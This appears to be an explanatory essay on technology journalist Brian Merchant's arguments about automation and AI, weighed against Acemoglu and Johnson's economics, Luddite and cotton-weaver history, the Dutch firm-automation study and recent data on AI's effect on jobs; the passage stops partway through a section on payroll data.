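# Brian Merchant and economists on automation, productivity and who benefits

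## Merchant's work and the economic terms in the dispute

Automation means using machines or software for tasks that employers used to pay people to do. Economists have argued for two centuries over whether it helps or hurts workers. Brian Merchant, an American technology journalist, has argued the workers' side since 2019, first about robots and self-service kiosks and more recently about artificial intelligence. He draws on history and on economists' work, though he disputes some of their conclusions. He makes three main claims that economists can test: that automation does not reliably raise workers' pay, that the promise of new jobs hides real losses, and that the division of the gains is a political question.

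Merchant ran a project called Automaton at the technology site Gizmodo in 2019. In his opening post, *Introducing Automaton*, he promised two pieces a week on what automation was doing to people's working lives. He also said he saw "great promise" in automation. He wrote that nobody needs to spend a life picking strawberries by hand or taking calls from angry customers, so long as the people who now live on those wages get something decent in exchange. He became technology columnist of the *Los Angeles Times* in 2023 and later that year published *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a sympathetic history of the Luddites. Roush (2024) reported that he lost the job in a round of layoffs in January 2024.

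He then joined the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research organization, as journalist in residence. According to Talking Biz News, his task was to examine AI companies' business models, and the institute lists a November 2024 report by him on that subject. His newsletter, which shares its name with the book, has more than 45,000 subscribers. Its best-known feature is "AI Killed My Job", a series of workers' own accounts. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that by December 2025 the series had covered tech workers, translators, artists and copywriters.

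### The Luddites as Merchant reads them

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s in a dispute over wages, quality and working conditions. The raids began in Nottingham in 1811 and had mostly stopped by 1813, after armed guards repelled an attack on a large Yorkshire mill and the authorities hanged some of the men. "Luddite" has since come to mean someone who fears technology, which Merchant thinks gets the history backwards. In 99% Invisible's *Blood in the Machine*, a podcast episode about the book, he described the raiders as selective. They first wrote to a factory owner, in the name of the mythical Ned Ludd, and told him to take certain machines down. If he refused, they came at night and smashed those machines, but left alone the hand looms the trade had used for generations.

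One of the Luddites' targets was the wide frame. Merchant explained their grievance to Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, in the July 2026 podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*. Stocking knitters already used a machine, the stocking frame, to make each stocking in one piece. With the wide frame, a less skilled worker could quickly make pieces of cloth and stitch them into stockings, but the seams soon gave way. The wide frame was a minor engineering advance, but it let owners sell worse stockings and do without trained knitters.

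Selective raids do not settle the matter, because workers who only wanted to destroy whatever threatened their jobs would also have spared the hand looms. The cloth workers' earlier demands are better evidence. They petitioned Parliament to enforce existing laws, including a seven-year apprenticeship and quality standards, and asked employers to introduce the machines gradually. Parliament repealed the laws, the employers refused, and forming a union was a crime. The workers would not have tried to negotiate a gradual introduction if they had objected to machinery as such. Merchant's reading, that they opposed the terms on which owners used the machines, is therefore fairly well supported, though he admits that the Luddites "left very little trace". Much of the record comes from threatening letters, newspapers and the magistrates who hunted them, so any account of their motives has to fill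 gaps.

### The 2019 argument: managers decide

Merchant applied the same idea to the present in a 2019 article for Gizmodo, where he wrote that the threat to people's jobs comes from management, not robots.

Merchant's argument starts from the undisputed point that robots do not seek jobs. Whenever a machine replaces a worker, someone chose to buy or build it, and in a firm that person is a manager or an owner. Merchant adds that managers mostly make this choice to save on labor, although he grants that they also do it for efficiency and safety, and that the machine sometimes does the work better. His last premise is that a headline about robots stealing jobs leaves out the person who made the choice, and that readers who see automation as something no one controls will prepare for it instead of asking whether a particular purchase was a good idea.

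CNN, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and Gizmodo itself had all run such headlines, and Merchant admitted to the habit too. His own launch post for Automaton described the Luddites smashing looms "that were taking their jobs". He argued that when people say the robots are coming, they usually mean that a chief executive wants to cut the operating budget by 15 percent and has just heard a sales pitch for software that does the work of thirty people in accounts payable.

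This shows that people make the decision, but Merchant's argument also requires that they could have decided otherwise, and competition is the obvious reason to doubt that. If one restaurant chain replaces its cashiers with kiosks and cuts its prices, a rival that keeps its cashiers loses customers, and its board eventually replaces the manager with one who buys kiosks. Merchant half conceded the point in his article, writing that managers "may feel as if they have no choice", since they have shareholders and bosses of their own to answer to. He insisted that these are still decisions. He is right, but we can learn little about managers' character from a decision that every surviving firm makes in the same way.

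*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models automation as an arms race, states the objection more precisely. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings, but the loss of those workers' spending is shared with other firms. Every firm in the model foresees this and automates anyway, to a greater extent than even a planner who cared nothing for workers would choose. The model is simple, with one sector, one period and identical firms. According to the paper, the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough.

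Merchant could answer that firms compete within limits set by law and bargaining. A mill that may not employ children is at no disadvantage to a competitor bound by the same law. The old textile statutes worked this way until some owners ignored them and Parliament repealed them, so the competition that ruined the knitters was partly the result of a political decision. In 2025, Merchant told Charter, a workplace publication, that workers need "a union contract or something codified in law" to stop firms from replacing them with AI.

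In April 2026 a court in the Chinese city of Hangzhou upheld a ruling that a technology company had unlawfully dismissed a senior worker whom it had replaced with AI. The court found that the company's grounds did not amount to downsizing or operational difficulty, and did not make it impossible to keep employing the worker, according to Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the court published the case as one of a set of "typical examples". Other firms in the city therefore have reason to expect the same treatment. They can still automate the task, but they cannot count on the automation as a lawful reason to fire someone.

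In the American example, described in NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*, journalists at the news company Politico won a case over an AI tool that wrote reports for subscribers. Management had launched the tool without the notice, bargaining and human oversight that the union contract required.

How far this rescues Merchant's argument depends on how many firms the limit covers. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that no amount of bargaining will slow the race to automate and that only a tax on automation will. That is easy to believe of a contract at a single firm, because the firm's rivals can still automate. It is less obvious for an agreement that covers most of an industry, which Hollywood's screenwriters sought when they struck in 2023, partly to stop studios from having AI draft scripts and paying writers less to fix them. National law has the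 same weakness as a single-firm contract, because foreign firms can undercut domestic ones. Bateman raised this with Merchant, who replied that the fear of China is "90% plus specious" and talked mostly about surveillance and war, without answering the question about commercial competition.

### The terms economists use

Economists have more exact terms than journalists do for what an employer gains by automating and what workers lose. For example, a translation agency might employ ten translators who together finish 100 pages a day, then buy software that lets four of them finish as many.

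Labor productivity is output per hour worked or per worker, averaged over all workers. At the agency, it rises from 10 pages a day per translator to 25. Marginal productivity of labor is the output that one more worker would add, and it determines how much an employer gains by hiring. The two measures often rise together, but they don't have to. If the software already drafts nearly everything, a fifth translator might add only three pages a day, so the agency would have little reason to hire or offer higher wages despite its average of 25. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson build much of *Power and Progress* (2023), a book Merchant draws on, around the gap between average and marginal productivity.

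The labor share is the part of national income, or of a firm's income, that goes to workers. If the agency takes in $20,000 a week and pays each translator $1,200, its labor share falls from 60 percent with ten translators to 24 percent with four. The remaining translators earn the same wage as before, but most of the money once spent on wages now goes to the owner and the software company.

New tasks are work that a technology creates for people, which can offset the work it takes over. The agency might, for instance, hire someone to build the specialized glossaries that the software needs for legal or medical texts. There may not be enough of these jobs, and they may not go to the displaced translators. The economist James Bessen's research on firms that automate bears on both questions.

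Deskilling, a word Merchant uses, means reorganizing a job so that it needs less skill and the employer can pay less for it. A translation agency deskills the work when it stops asking for translations and pays people a lower rate to correct software's drafts. Deskilling need not eliminate any jobs, which is one reason people who count only jobs when arguing about automation tend to miss what Merchant is describing.

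### What workers' testimony can show

Merchant draws on history and workers' testimony. He uses historical cases to argue that a pattern has occurred before, although one episode from the 1810s is not enough to establish how often it recurs. The testimony comes from workers who answered his call for stories. He told Bateman that he had talked to "hundreds of workers" by July 2026 and that the sample is "a little bit self selecting".

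Accounts like these are good at showing how a change happens. Translators say that their work shifts from translating to checking what the software produced, and that employers then lower the rate, saying that checking takes less skill. Illustrators and copywriters report the steepest losses in work for internal use, such as art for company presentations, where a picture 60 or 70 percent as good will do because no customer sees it. Other workers say that managers use the threat of replacement by AI as leverage, which makes people afraid to ask for a raise. An employment survey could miss all of this, because the translator is still a translator, the illustrator still draws magazine covers, and the survey doesn't count workers who decided not to ask for a raise.

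We can't tell from the stories how common these experiences are. Several hundred accounts could come from a trade in which almost everyone has lost income or from one in which a few percent have, because nobody knows how many people had nothing to report. A series called "AI Killed My Job" will not attract many translators whose business is doing well. Merchant also told Charter that he had expected to find managers using AI to squeeze more work out of people and that the responses bore this out, but the confirmation is weaker than it sounds because the invitation went to people whom AI had already affected. Workers also see only one side of a firm. After a Google employee told Merchant about colleagues feeding AI-generated code into key infrastructure, the company replied to Charter that its engineers rigorously review such code.

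Surveys of employers give a very different impression. Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, reports that more than 90 percent of executives saw no effect of AI on employment, and almost as many saw none on labor productivity. Merchant's informants could all still be telling the truth, even if nine in ten firms had changed nothing. An executive who has cut freelancers' rates can also honestly report no effect on employment.

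Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, supplements the stories with broader data, discussing an analysis of reviews that employees post on the job site Glassdoor. Among reviews that mention AI, the positive share fell from 81 percent in 2019 to 43 percent in 2026. People in leadership roles were the most favorable, and insurance claims adjusters were 98 percent negative. He concludes that feelings about AI at work probably depend on how much power a person has there. The data mostly fit that conclusion, but software engineers and recruiters also leaned positive, and few of them hold leadership roles. Reviewers also select themselves, though they were not answering a call for stories of harm.

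The reviews matter because Merchant's current position is a claim about frequency, which needs numbers to support it. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) writes that AI has not replaced tens of millions of workers; "it's mostly making them miserable." The Glassdoor figures provide some numbers on the misery, but they measure mood and don't show what has happened to pay.

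## Why higher productivity need not raise wages: Merchant and "Power and Progress"

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. They call the belief that it does the "productivity bandwagon", and many economists would expect workers' pay to catch up in this way once AI makes firms more productive. *Power and Progress* argues against the bandwagon using a thousand years of history. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) makes the case more narrowly, testing it on the English cotton industry. It argues that pay follows productivity only if the technology raises the marginal productivity of labor and workers have enough power to claim a share.

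### A mill that automates

An invented example shows how the first condition can fail. A mill's 100 workers make 1,000 units of cloth a day, and each earns the value of 6 units. The owner installs machines, keeps 40 of the workers at the same pay and makes 1,100 units a day.

| Invented mill, per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 40 |
| Output | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Output per worker | 10 | 27.5 |
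| Pay per worker | 6 | 6 |
| Total wages | 600 | 240 |
| Labor share | 60% | about 22% |
| Left for the owner and the machines | 400 | 860 |

Pay per worker equals output per worker multiplied by the labor share. Before automation that is 10 × 0.60, or 6, and afterwards it is 27.5 × 0.218, which is also 6. Pay keeps pace with productivity only if the labor share holds steady, and anyone who trusts the bandwagon assumes that it will.

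The bet can fail because marginal productivity need not rise with the average, as at the translation agency. A forty-first worker at the automated mill might add only 3 units, too few to justify paying 6. In the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula for an economy's output, the two always rise together because marginal productivity is a fixed fraction of the average. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that the fixed fraction is an assumption that fails when automation gives machines the tasks that made workers worth hiring. They grant that average and marginal productivity also rise together if output grows in proportion to inputs and capital gets no more expensive as firms demand more of it.

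The 60 displaced workers could still benefit. The mill might sell enough extra cloth to take them back, though at the new output per worker it would have to sell 2,750 units to employ all 100. Other industries might expand, either because they use cheap cloth or because customers have money left over. Acemoglu and Johnson put most weight on new tasks, which raise both the marginal productivity of labor and the labor share.

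### Machines that save little

The cost of the machines matters a great deal to the workers. If the owner rents them for 400 units a day, wages and rent come to 640, or 0.58 per unit of cloth. That is only 3 percent less than the earlier 0.60, even though output per worker has nearly tripled. The owner still gains, clearing 460 instead of 400, but the mill can't cut its price enough to sell 2,750 units, and its customers have almost nothing extra to spend elsewhere. If the rent were 100, the cost per unit would fall by about half, and workers would have a much better chance of being rehired at the mill or finding work elsewhere.

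Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call machines of the first kind "so-so technologies". MIT Sloan gives the examples of self-checkout kiosks and automated telephone service. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that a mediocre machine can displace as many people as a brilliant one while creating much less wealth to employ them again, which runs against the usual fear of brilliant machines. A mediocre machine also leaves the workers and the owner less to bargain over. At a rent of 400, the 40 remaining workers could push their pay up to 7.5 before the owner was worse off than before the machines came, compared with 15 at a rent of 100. Where pay settles between 6 and that ceiling depends on bargaining power, Acemoglu and Johnson's second condition.

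Merchant used the same two examples in a 2019 essay for Gizmodo on what he called "shitty automation". One manufacturer had promised stores that a self-checkout lane costing about $30,000 would pay for itself in 12 to 18 months. Another claimed that four stations with one attendant would save about 150 hours of labor a week. Merchant countered with the cost of software and maintenance, the staff needed to help confused shoppers, and a study that put losses from theft at 4 percent, double the usual rate. He suspected that a full accounting might show stores losing money. Alexandra Mateescu, a researcher he interviewed, thought the machines might yield a very small profit, enough for a supermarket with thin margins.

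The essay doesn't cite Acemoglu and came out four years before *Power and Progress*, so it shows only that the two arguments are similar. Merchant also counts the shopper's unpaid work, which the mill calculation leaves out. A store's output per employee rises when customers scan their own groceries, even if the scanning takes just as long as before.

### The cotton weavers

Cotton makes a good test because the industry mechanized twice, with opposite results for workers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. Some hand spinners lost their work, but the cheap yarn created demand for weavers, who still worked at home on hand looms. Weaving was easy to learn, and many former spinners took it up. By one account, weavers in the 1780s and 1790s earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

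Then factory owners mechanized weaving too. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, about 14,000 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. According to the wage series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, a handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Few weavers could move to the new factories, which employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820. Factory pay in cotton rose only from 121 pence in 1806 to 124 in 1820.

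David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told fellow members of Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, since he sat on a committee that heard about it.

The weavers had little power to demand a share of the gains. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law forbade workers to bargain together. Mill owners also had an understanding not to hire people who had quit another local mill. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, prosperity became widely shared after about 1850. By then railways and heavy industry had created new tasks in repair, design and clerical work, and workers were gaining the vote and the right to negotiate through unions.

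The timing of the fall in pay fits the power loom less neatly than this account implies. Average pay across the cotton industry had already fallen from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 in 1815, when Britain had only a few thousand power looms and the early models had been hardly faster than a hand loom. Meanwhile, the number of handloom weavers grew from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, which alone would have pushed rates down. The power loom therefore explains the weavers' losses in the 1820s better than those in the 1810s, but the weavers are still a strong case against the bandwagon, because they got poorer while their industry's productivity soared.

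There is also a dispute over whether the rest of the country shared the weavers' experience. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in his *Book review* of *Power and Progress*, cites the economic historian Crafts, who found that real wages rose by about 12 percent and output per worker by about 16 percent between 1770 and 1820. By the same arithmetic as in the mill example, those figures would lower a labor share of 60 percent to about 58 percent. Crafts also found that profits took a much larger share of national income by 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords. On these numbers, wages did rise with productivity, as the bandwagon idea holds, but very slowly, because productivity itself grew by less than 0.4 percent a year.

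Acemoglu and Johnson prefer other price and wage data, which show almost no rise in real wages before the later 1820s. They report estimates of real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 that range from 8 to 40 percent, and even the highest is only about half a percent a year. They acknowledge wide agreement that wages rose steadily from the mid- or late 1830s. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which the two economists help direct, therefore overstates the book's findings when it says the book shows stagnant incomes for the first hundred years of English industrialization.

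Crafts's averages are consistent with the weavers' collapse. Merchant claims that automation does not *reliably* raise workers' pay, and the weavers' case is enough to support that. Showing that workers in general lost out for decades would require the more pessimistic national figures, which remain in dispute.

Smith also objects that China and Bangladesh industrialized with descendants of the same textile machines, yet wages in China soared and incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990. This is consistent with Acemoglu and Johnson's theory, in which the result depends on how much more cloth the industry can sell and what other work is available. Large export sales can't fully explain the difference from Britain, where cotton rose from 6 percent of exports in the 1780s to 42 percent by 1816. Perhaps Chinese workers had more industries to move into. But because the theory can explain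 either outcome afterwards, it is not much help in predicting the next one.

Acemoglu's main evidence for recent decades concerns inequality. He and Restrepo found that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the change in wage inequality between groups of American workers from 1980 to about 2016, according to MIT Economics' *Study*. Smith accepts that automation may have made pay more unequal, but argues that average pay, including benefits, has largely kept up with productivity. The two positions are compatible because average pay can keep up with productivity even if the workers whom machines replace suffer large losses.

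### Where Merchant and the economists part

Merchant's views match Acemoglu and Johnson's, but there is less evidence that he drew on their work. In his conversation with Bateman, he covers the same history, from the early factories to the postwar car plants, without naming either economist. All three sympathize with the Luddites. Acemoglu told the podcast Social Science Bites that the period's weaving machines tended to be good for factory owners and less good for workers whose wages fell, though he said he was "absolutely" not suggesting that people should make clothes by hand.

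Part of the likeness may come from a shared source, the historian E. P. Thompson. Acemoglu and Johnson rely on Thompson, who stressed that weavers lost control of their hours and working lives as well as their income. Merchant told Bateman that the Luddites were fighting the factory system more than the machinery. He also credited unnamed scholars with the idea that class consciousness first developed in the Luddite years, which is close to Thompson's thesis.

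The economists differ from Merchant mainly over what to change. Acemoglu and Johnson want developers to build different tools, now called pro-worker AI, that give workers better information for solving problems and making decisions, and so create new tasks for them. In April 2026 Acemoglu called for "shifting the goal of AI from automation to collaboration" (Daniel 2026, *The AI job apocalypse is avoidable*). He has also called the marketing of AI agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition" (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, *AI agents are not your coworkers*).

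Merchant puts more weight on who decides how an employer introduces a tool, whatever the tool is. He told Bateman that the outcome "comes down to the level of democracy that the worker has over the technology". In an interview with RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, he called the present arrangement anti-democratic because the people who can raise huge sums of venture capital decide what to build.

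At a translation agency, Acemoglu and Johnson's approach would favor software that helps a translator resolve a difficult legal term over software that drafts the whole contract. Merchant's approach would give translators a say in whether checking a draft pays less than writing one. Neither approach is enough alone. Software that helps an expert may also let a novice do the job, and an employer who faces no organized staff can then pay everyone the novice's rate. The economists accept this. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work* warns that workers will need political and bargaining power even if AI creates new tasks for them. But a say over the drafting software can't make another translator worth hiring if the software leaves that person nothing useful to do.

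Merchant comes closest to the economists' view at the end of his self-checkout essay, where he quotes Mateescu. She said stores could have used the machines to help cashiers and shoppers, but that would have defeated the purpose of buying them, which was to cut labor costs. If she is right, a better design is of little use until someone changes what stores want from the machines.

Both sides also point to the American car industry after the Second World War. Merchant told Bateman that car workers could then afford houses and had good pensions, and he credits unions with winning them part of the gains from automation. Acemoglu and Johnson give much of the credit to technologies that created as much work as they removed. The period had both strong unions and plenty of new tasks, so it can't show which mattered more.

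Two reviewers of *Power and Progress* think its history makes a stronger case for organizing workers than for redirecting technology. Loungani, in *Live Long and Prosper*, a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, concludes from the book's own evidence that worker organization is the most important step. Smith notes that the American unions the book describes in the 1960s demanded training for the new machines rather than different machines.

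Giving workers control can also mean higher prices for customers. Bateman told Merchant about a local grocery cooperative that pays its staff well and never seems to lose any of them, but is so expensive that he increasingly shops at an ordinary supermarket. Merchant replied that the cooperative was an extreme case and that he would welcome a world with less "cheap crap" in it. That position is easier to take for people who can afford the alternative. If the owner of the invented mill passed on the whole saving, the machines would cut the price of cloth by about 2 percent at a rent of 400 and by about 29 percent at a rent of 100. Customers would lose that price cut if the workers blocked the machines. They therefore lose least from worker control when the technology is so-so, which is the kind Merchant complains about most.

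### Can anyone steer innovation?

Smith mainly disputes the idea that inventors choose from a "menu" of technologies, some of which replace workers and some of which help them. He finds no case in the book of a union or government pushing a company toward a different technology for workers' benefit. He also doubts that anyone can tell beforehand which kind an invention will be. Experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed. Acemoglu and Johnson count the telegraph as good for workers, but it put messengers out of work as well as employing operators. Smith suspects they class it as helpful mainly because wages were rising at the time.

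Acemoglu and Johnson answer in their 2024 paper that the direction of technology is "highly malleable" and responds to economic incentives and to the power of the people it affects. They point to American manufacturers, who standardized parts and processes so that unskilled workers could produce more. Smith had already asked how this differed from British machines that let unskilled workers make cloth, and Acemoglu and Johnson give no clear answer except that the American results were better. The American case suggests that firms design machines around the workers they can get, but it doesn't show that a government could predict and choose the effect.

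*Power and Progress* proposes subsidizing technologies that raise the labor share. Acemoglu and Johnson admit that a tax on automation is not yet practical, because automation is hard to tell apart from other uses of digital tools. Smith thinks the subsidy has the same problem and that a panel of experts judging inventions would be "throwing darts at a dartboard". He would rather raise workers' incomes afterwards, for instance with wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income. But he adds that if entrepreneurs have any foresight, a wage subsidy would encourage them to create technologies that make workers worth hiring. This would also steer innovation, through prices instead of officials, so Smith is closer to Acemoglu and Johnson than the tone of his review suggests.

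His objection is weaker against Merchant, whose approach doesn't require predicting a new tool's effects, because workers with a say over the tool can respond to those effects once it arrives.

Paul Seabright of the Toulouse School of Economics, reviewing the book for the TLS (2023), shares the doubt about prediction. He writes that almost every technology helps some workers and replaces others, and that the balance is hard to know in advance. He also complains that the book attacks "techno-optimists" without naming many, and that it contradicts itself by saying that technology alone never raises wages and then crediting technology for the good pay of the 1950s and 1960s. The 2024 paper partly addresses both complaints. It names Ricardo as an early believer in the bandwagon and cites current economists who expect automation to benefit workers in the end. It also states that workers need both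 helpful technology and power, so crediting the technology of the 1950s need not mean that it was enough.

Seabright's historical correction is harder to answer. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that medieval elites took most of the gains from better farming, but Seabright points out that peasants' real wages in Western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death and fell again more than a century later because the population grew. Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that a shortage of workers gave peasants bargaining power, but that would strengthen Smith's complaint that their definition of power, the ability to achieve one's objectives, is so broad that it can explain any outcome.

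*The Economist* broadened the criticism in August 2026 with an article calling Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing". According to the blog post *I can't help it, the road just rolls out behind me*, the article criticizes his work on AI and his research on institutions, which it faults for weak evidence and imprecise theory. The research on institutions is about why some countries grow rich and others stay poor, and mistakes in it would not change what happened to the weavers' pay.

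Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu as a fairly orthodox economist who was attacked for challenging the power of big technology companies. Even if that motivated the attack, it doesn't answer the criticisms. Jacobin also concedes that his proposals are "all too vague", much as Smith had argued. Merchant is open to the same charge, and he acknowledged to Bateman that he ought to spend more time writing a manifesto on how to reach the "middle ground" he wants.

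## Whether new jobs make up for the jobs lost

Having a say over new machines does little for workers whose employer no longer needs them. Optimists think the economy will find other work for these people. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, made that case bluntly in May 2026 in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. The firm accuses pessimists of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistake of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. If the amount were fixed, every task that AI took over would leave one fewer for people.

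There is no fixed amount of work, because people's wants can grow. When a technology makes something cheaper, customers either buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and somebody has to supply what they buy. Households that spend less on food spend more on housing, health care and travel. New technology also creates occupations that nobody could have predicted. According to a16z, most of the jobs created since 1940 are in occupations that did not exist then. Early in the twentieth century, about a third of American workers were in farming. By 2017 only about 2 percent were, and farm output had almost tripled, but the country had not run out of work.

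This is a good answer to the claim that each job lost to a machine lowers total employment by one. It shows that the amount of work can grow, but not that it will always grow enough. The World Economic Forum (2020) reported on a study, co-written by Acemoglu, of industries that automated. In those industries, new openings for similar jobs roughly matched the jobs lost until 1987, but have fallen short since. Workers could still find jobs in other industries, but they can't count on new ones in the industry that automated.

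### Total employment and the people displaced

The claim that new jobs make up for lost ones can mean that total employment recovers, that the workers who lost their jobs recover, or that the new jobs are as good as the old. The farm figures support only the first of these. The move out of farming took about a century, so much of it could happen as farmers' children chose other work.

The essay's example of travel agents conflates these claims. American travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, and a16z writes that the rest "found work elsewhere in the economy". Its evidence is that the share of the population in work, adjusted for aging, is about the same as in 2000. That share would also be the same if every displaced agent had given up looking and an equal number of other people had found jobs. The essay adds that average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from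 87 to 99 percent of the general average. This is good news for the remaining agents, though the average would also rise if the worst-paid had left.

An occupation can grow while some of the people already in it lose earnings. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) used American administrative data to follow individual workers exposed to new technologies. Technologies that complemented workers raised employment and total pay in an occupation, but older and highly paid workers in it tended to lose earnings. The researchers explain this with a model in which workers' skills are tied to older technology and lose value when the technology changes.

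Better jobs may also be out of reach for the people who need them. The consultancy McKinsey expects the American economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, and the growing occupations to pay more on average. But in its report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million workers (with a range of 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupations. Only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. If these forecasts hold, optimists could be right about the number and quality of jobs but wrong about how displaced workers will fare.

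### The Dutch automation study

In 2019, Merchant found strong evidence of such losses in *Automatic Reaction*, a study of Dutch firms by James Bessen, Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and Wiljan van den Berge. The data covered 36,490 companies and about 5 million workers from 2000 to 2016. Workers whose employer automated lost 11 percent of one year's earnings over five years. In his Gizmodo article, *There’s an Automation Crisis Underway Right Now, It’s Just Mostly Invisible*, Merchant correctly reported these figures from the study's September 2019 draft.

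Dutch firms record what they pay outside suppliers for automation, which includes self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The economists looked for years in which a firm's automation spending, as a share of its other costs, was at least three times the average for its other years. A firm that usually spent 0.5 percent would need to spend at least 1.5 percent. About three in ten firms had at least one such year.

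*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020), a later draft, compares workers at these firms with workers whose own firms would automate at least five years later. Firms that never automated would have made a misleading comparison, because firms that automate tend to be growing faster anyway. All the workers had been with their employer for three years or more, and the economists matched them by sector, calendar year and earlier pay. Suppose one warehouse company automated in 2005 and another in 2011. If matched workers at the two companies had similar pay until 2005 and their pay then diverged, automation at the first company is the likely cause, provided nothing else set the companies apart.

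In the 2020 draft, the loss grew from about 1 percent of a year's pay in the year of automation to 3 percent in the fifth year. It totaled 10 percent of a year's pay, or around 4,000 euros, and benefits offset only about 15 percent of that. By the fifth year, workers were leaving automating firms at a rate of 12.5 percent a year, compared with 8.8 percent in the comparison group. Older workers were also more likely to retire early.

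Daily pay barely changed for people who had work, so the economists attribute the loss mostly to time without a job. The extra time out of work averaged about 13 days over the five years, which is only 4 percent of a year, so some of the loss probably came from falls in daily pay too small to distinguish from zero.

The published article of the same name, by Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), estimates the five-year loss at 9 percent of a year's earnings instead of 11. Merchant also reported the 2019 draft's finding that effects were similar across firms of all sizes, but the published article found larger losses at smaller firms and among older and middle-educated workers.

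Some workers could have lost a great deal even though the average loss was 9 percent of a year's pay over five years, or less than 2 percent a year, because that average includes everyone who kept their job. If one worker in ten bore the whole loss, for example, each would lose 90 percent of a year's pay. Bessen told Merchant that some of those who left still had no job five years later.

These losses support Merchant, but they don't refute the optimists on total employment, because the study compares one group of workers with another. If automation had created or destroyed jobs throughout the Netherlands, the change could have affected both groups, and the comparison would have missed it. The same team's *Firm-Level Automation* (2020) found that automating firms added jobs faster than other firms, although their job growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. In a summary of the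 worker study, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2023) note that automation displaces far fewer workers than mass layoffs do.

Bessen told Merchant that people who fear mass unemployment are "probably wrong" and that the real damage is to those already being hurt. Merchant agreed that no robot apocalypse was under way, but he predicted that automation would "add millions of workers to the unemployment rolls". The study can't support that prediction, because many workers who leave an automating firm find another job, and unemployment also depends on how many jobs other firms create.

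The results may not apply to every use of AI, since Bessen and colleagues found no comparable losses when firms invested in computers. A chatbot that answers customers in place of staff resembles the automation they measured, but a writing assistant that employees use may be more like the computers.

### Merchant on the "AI jobs apocalypse"

Since 2025, Merchant has rejected both the optimists' reassurance and the predictions of mass unemployment from executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. In September 2026 he wrote that the executives had been forecasting a jobs apocalypse for three years and that it had only "kind of" arrived. He sees more lower pay, deskilling, lost freelance commissions and managers using AI as a threat than outright replacement. The lump-of-labor charge therefore mostly doesn't apply to him, because expecting employers to keep people on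 worse terms doesn't require assuming that work will run out.

Merchant told Charter that he expects replacement to be limited because firms still need people to check and edit AI output and to "duct tape" it to their existing systems, though those people often work on worse terms. His example was the payments company Klarna, which had announced that it would replace 700 call-center workers with AI. In May 2025 its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna was trying out human workers again for customer-support gigs. Merchant sees this as a company replacing salaried staff with contract workers who are cheaper and have less job security.

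Merchant also warns against taking companies at their word when they blame AI for layoffs. He told Bateman that even Altman accuses some of them of "AI washing", or using AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway. The warning also applies to some of Merchant's own evidence, because his series includes people laid off by companies that said they were putting AI first, and a worker usually can't tell whether AI was the real reason for a layoff.

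He accepts that AI can open new markets. He told Bateman about using Google Translate in France and reading the buttons on ramen machines in Japan with his phone. Few tourists would have hired an interpreter for a week's vacation, so the software took no one's work, and he called this kind of use "great". He said trouble starts when AI competes with people who already sell the service. His example does little to support the optimists, who need new markets to create jobs, because a tourist with a translation app gains a useful service but employs hardly anyone.

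### Missing hires

Payroll data broadly support Merchant's doubts about mass unemployment, though they also show a loss that his series could easily miss. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their "Canaries in the Coal Mine" study with records from the payroll company ADP in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They found no economy-wide displacement linked to AI. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*.

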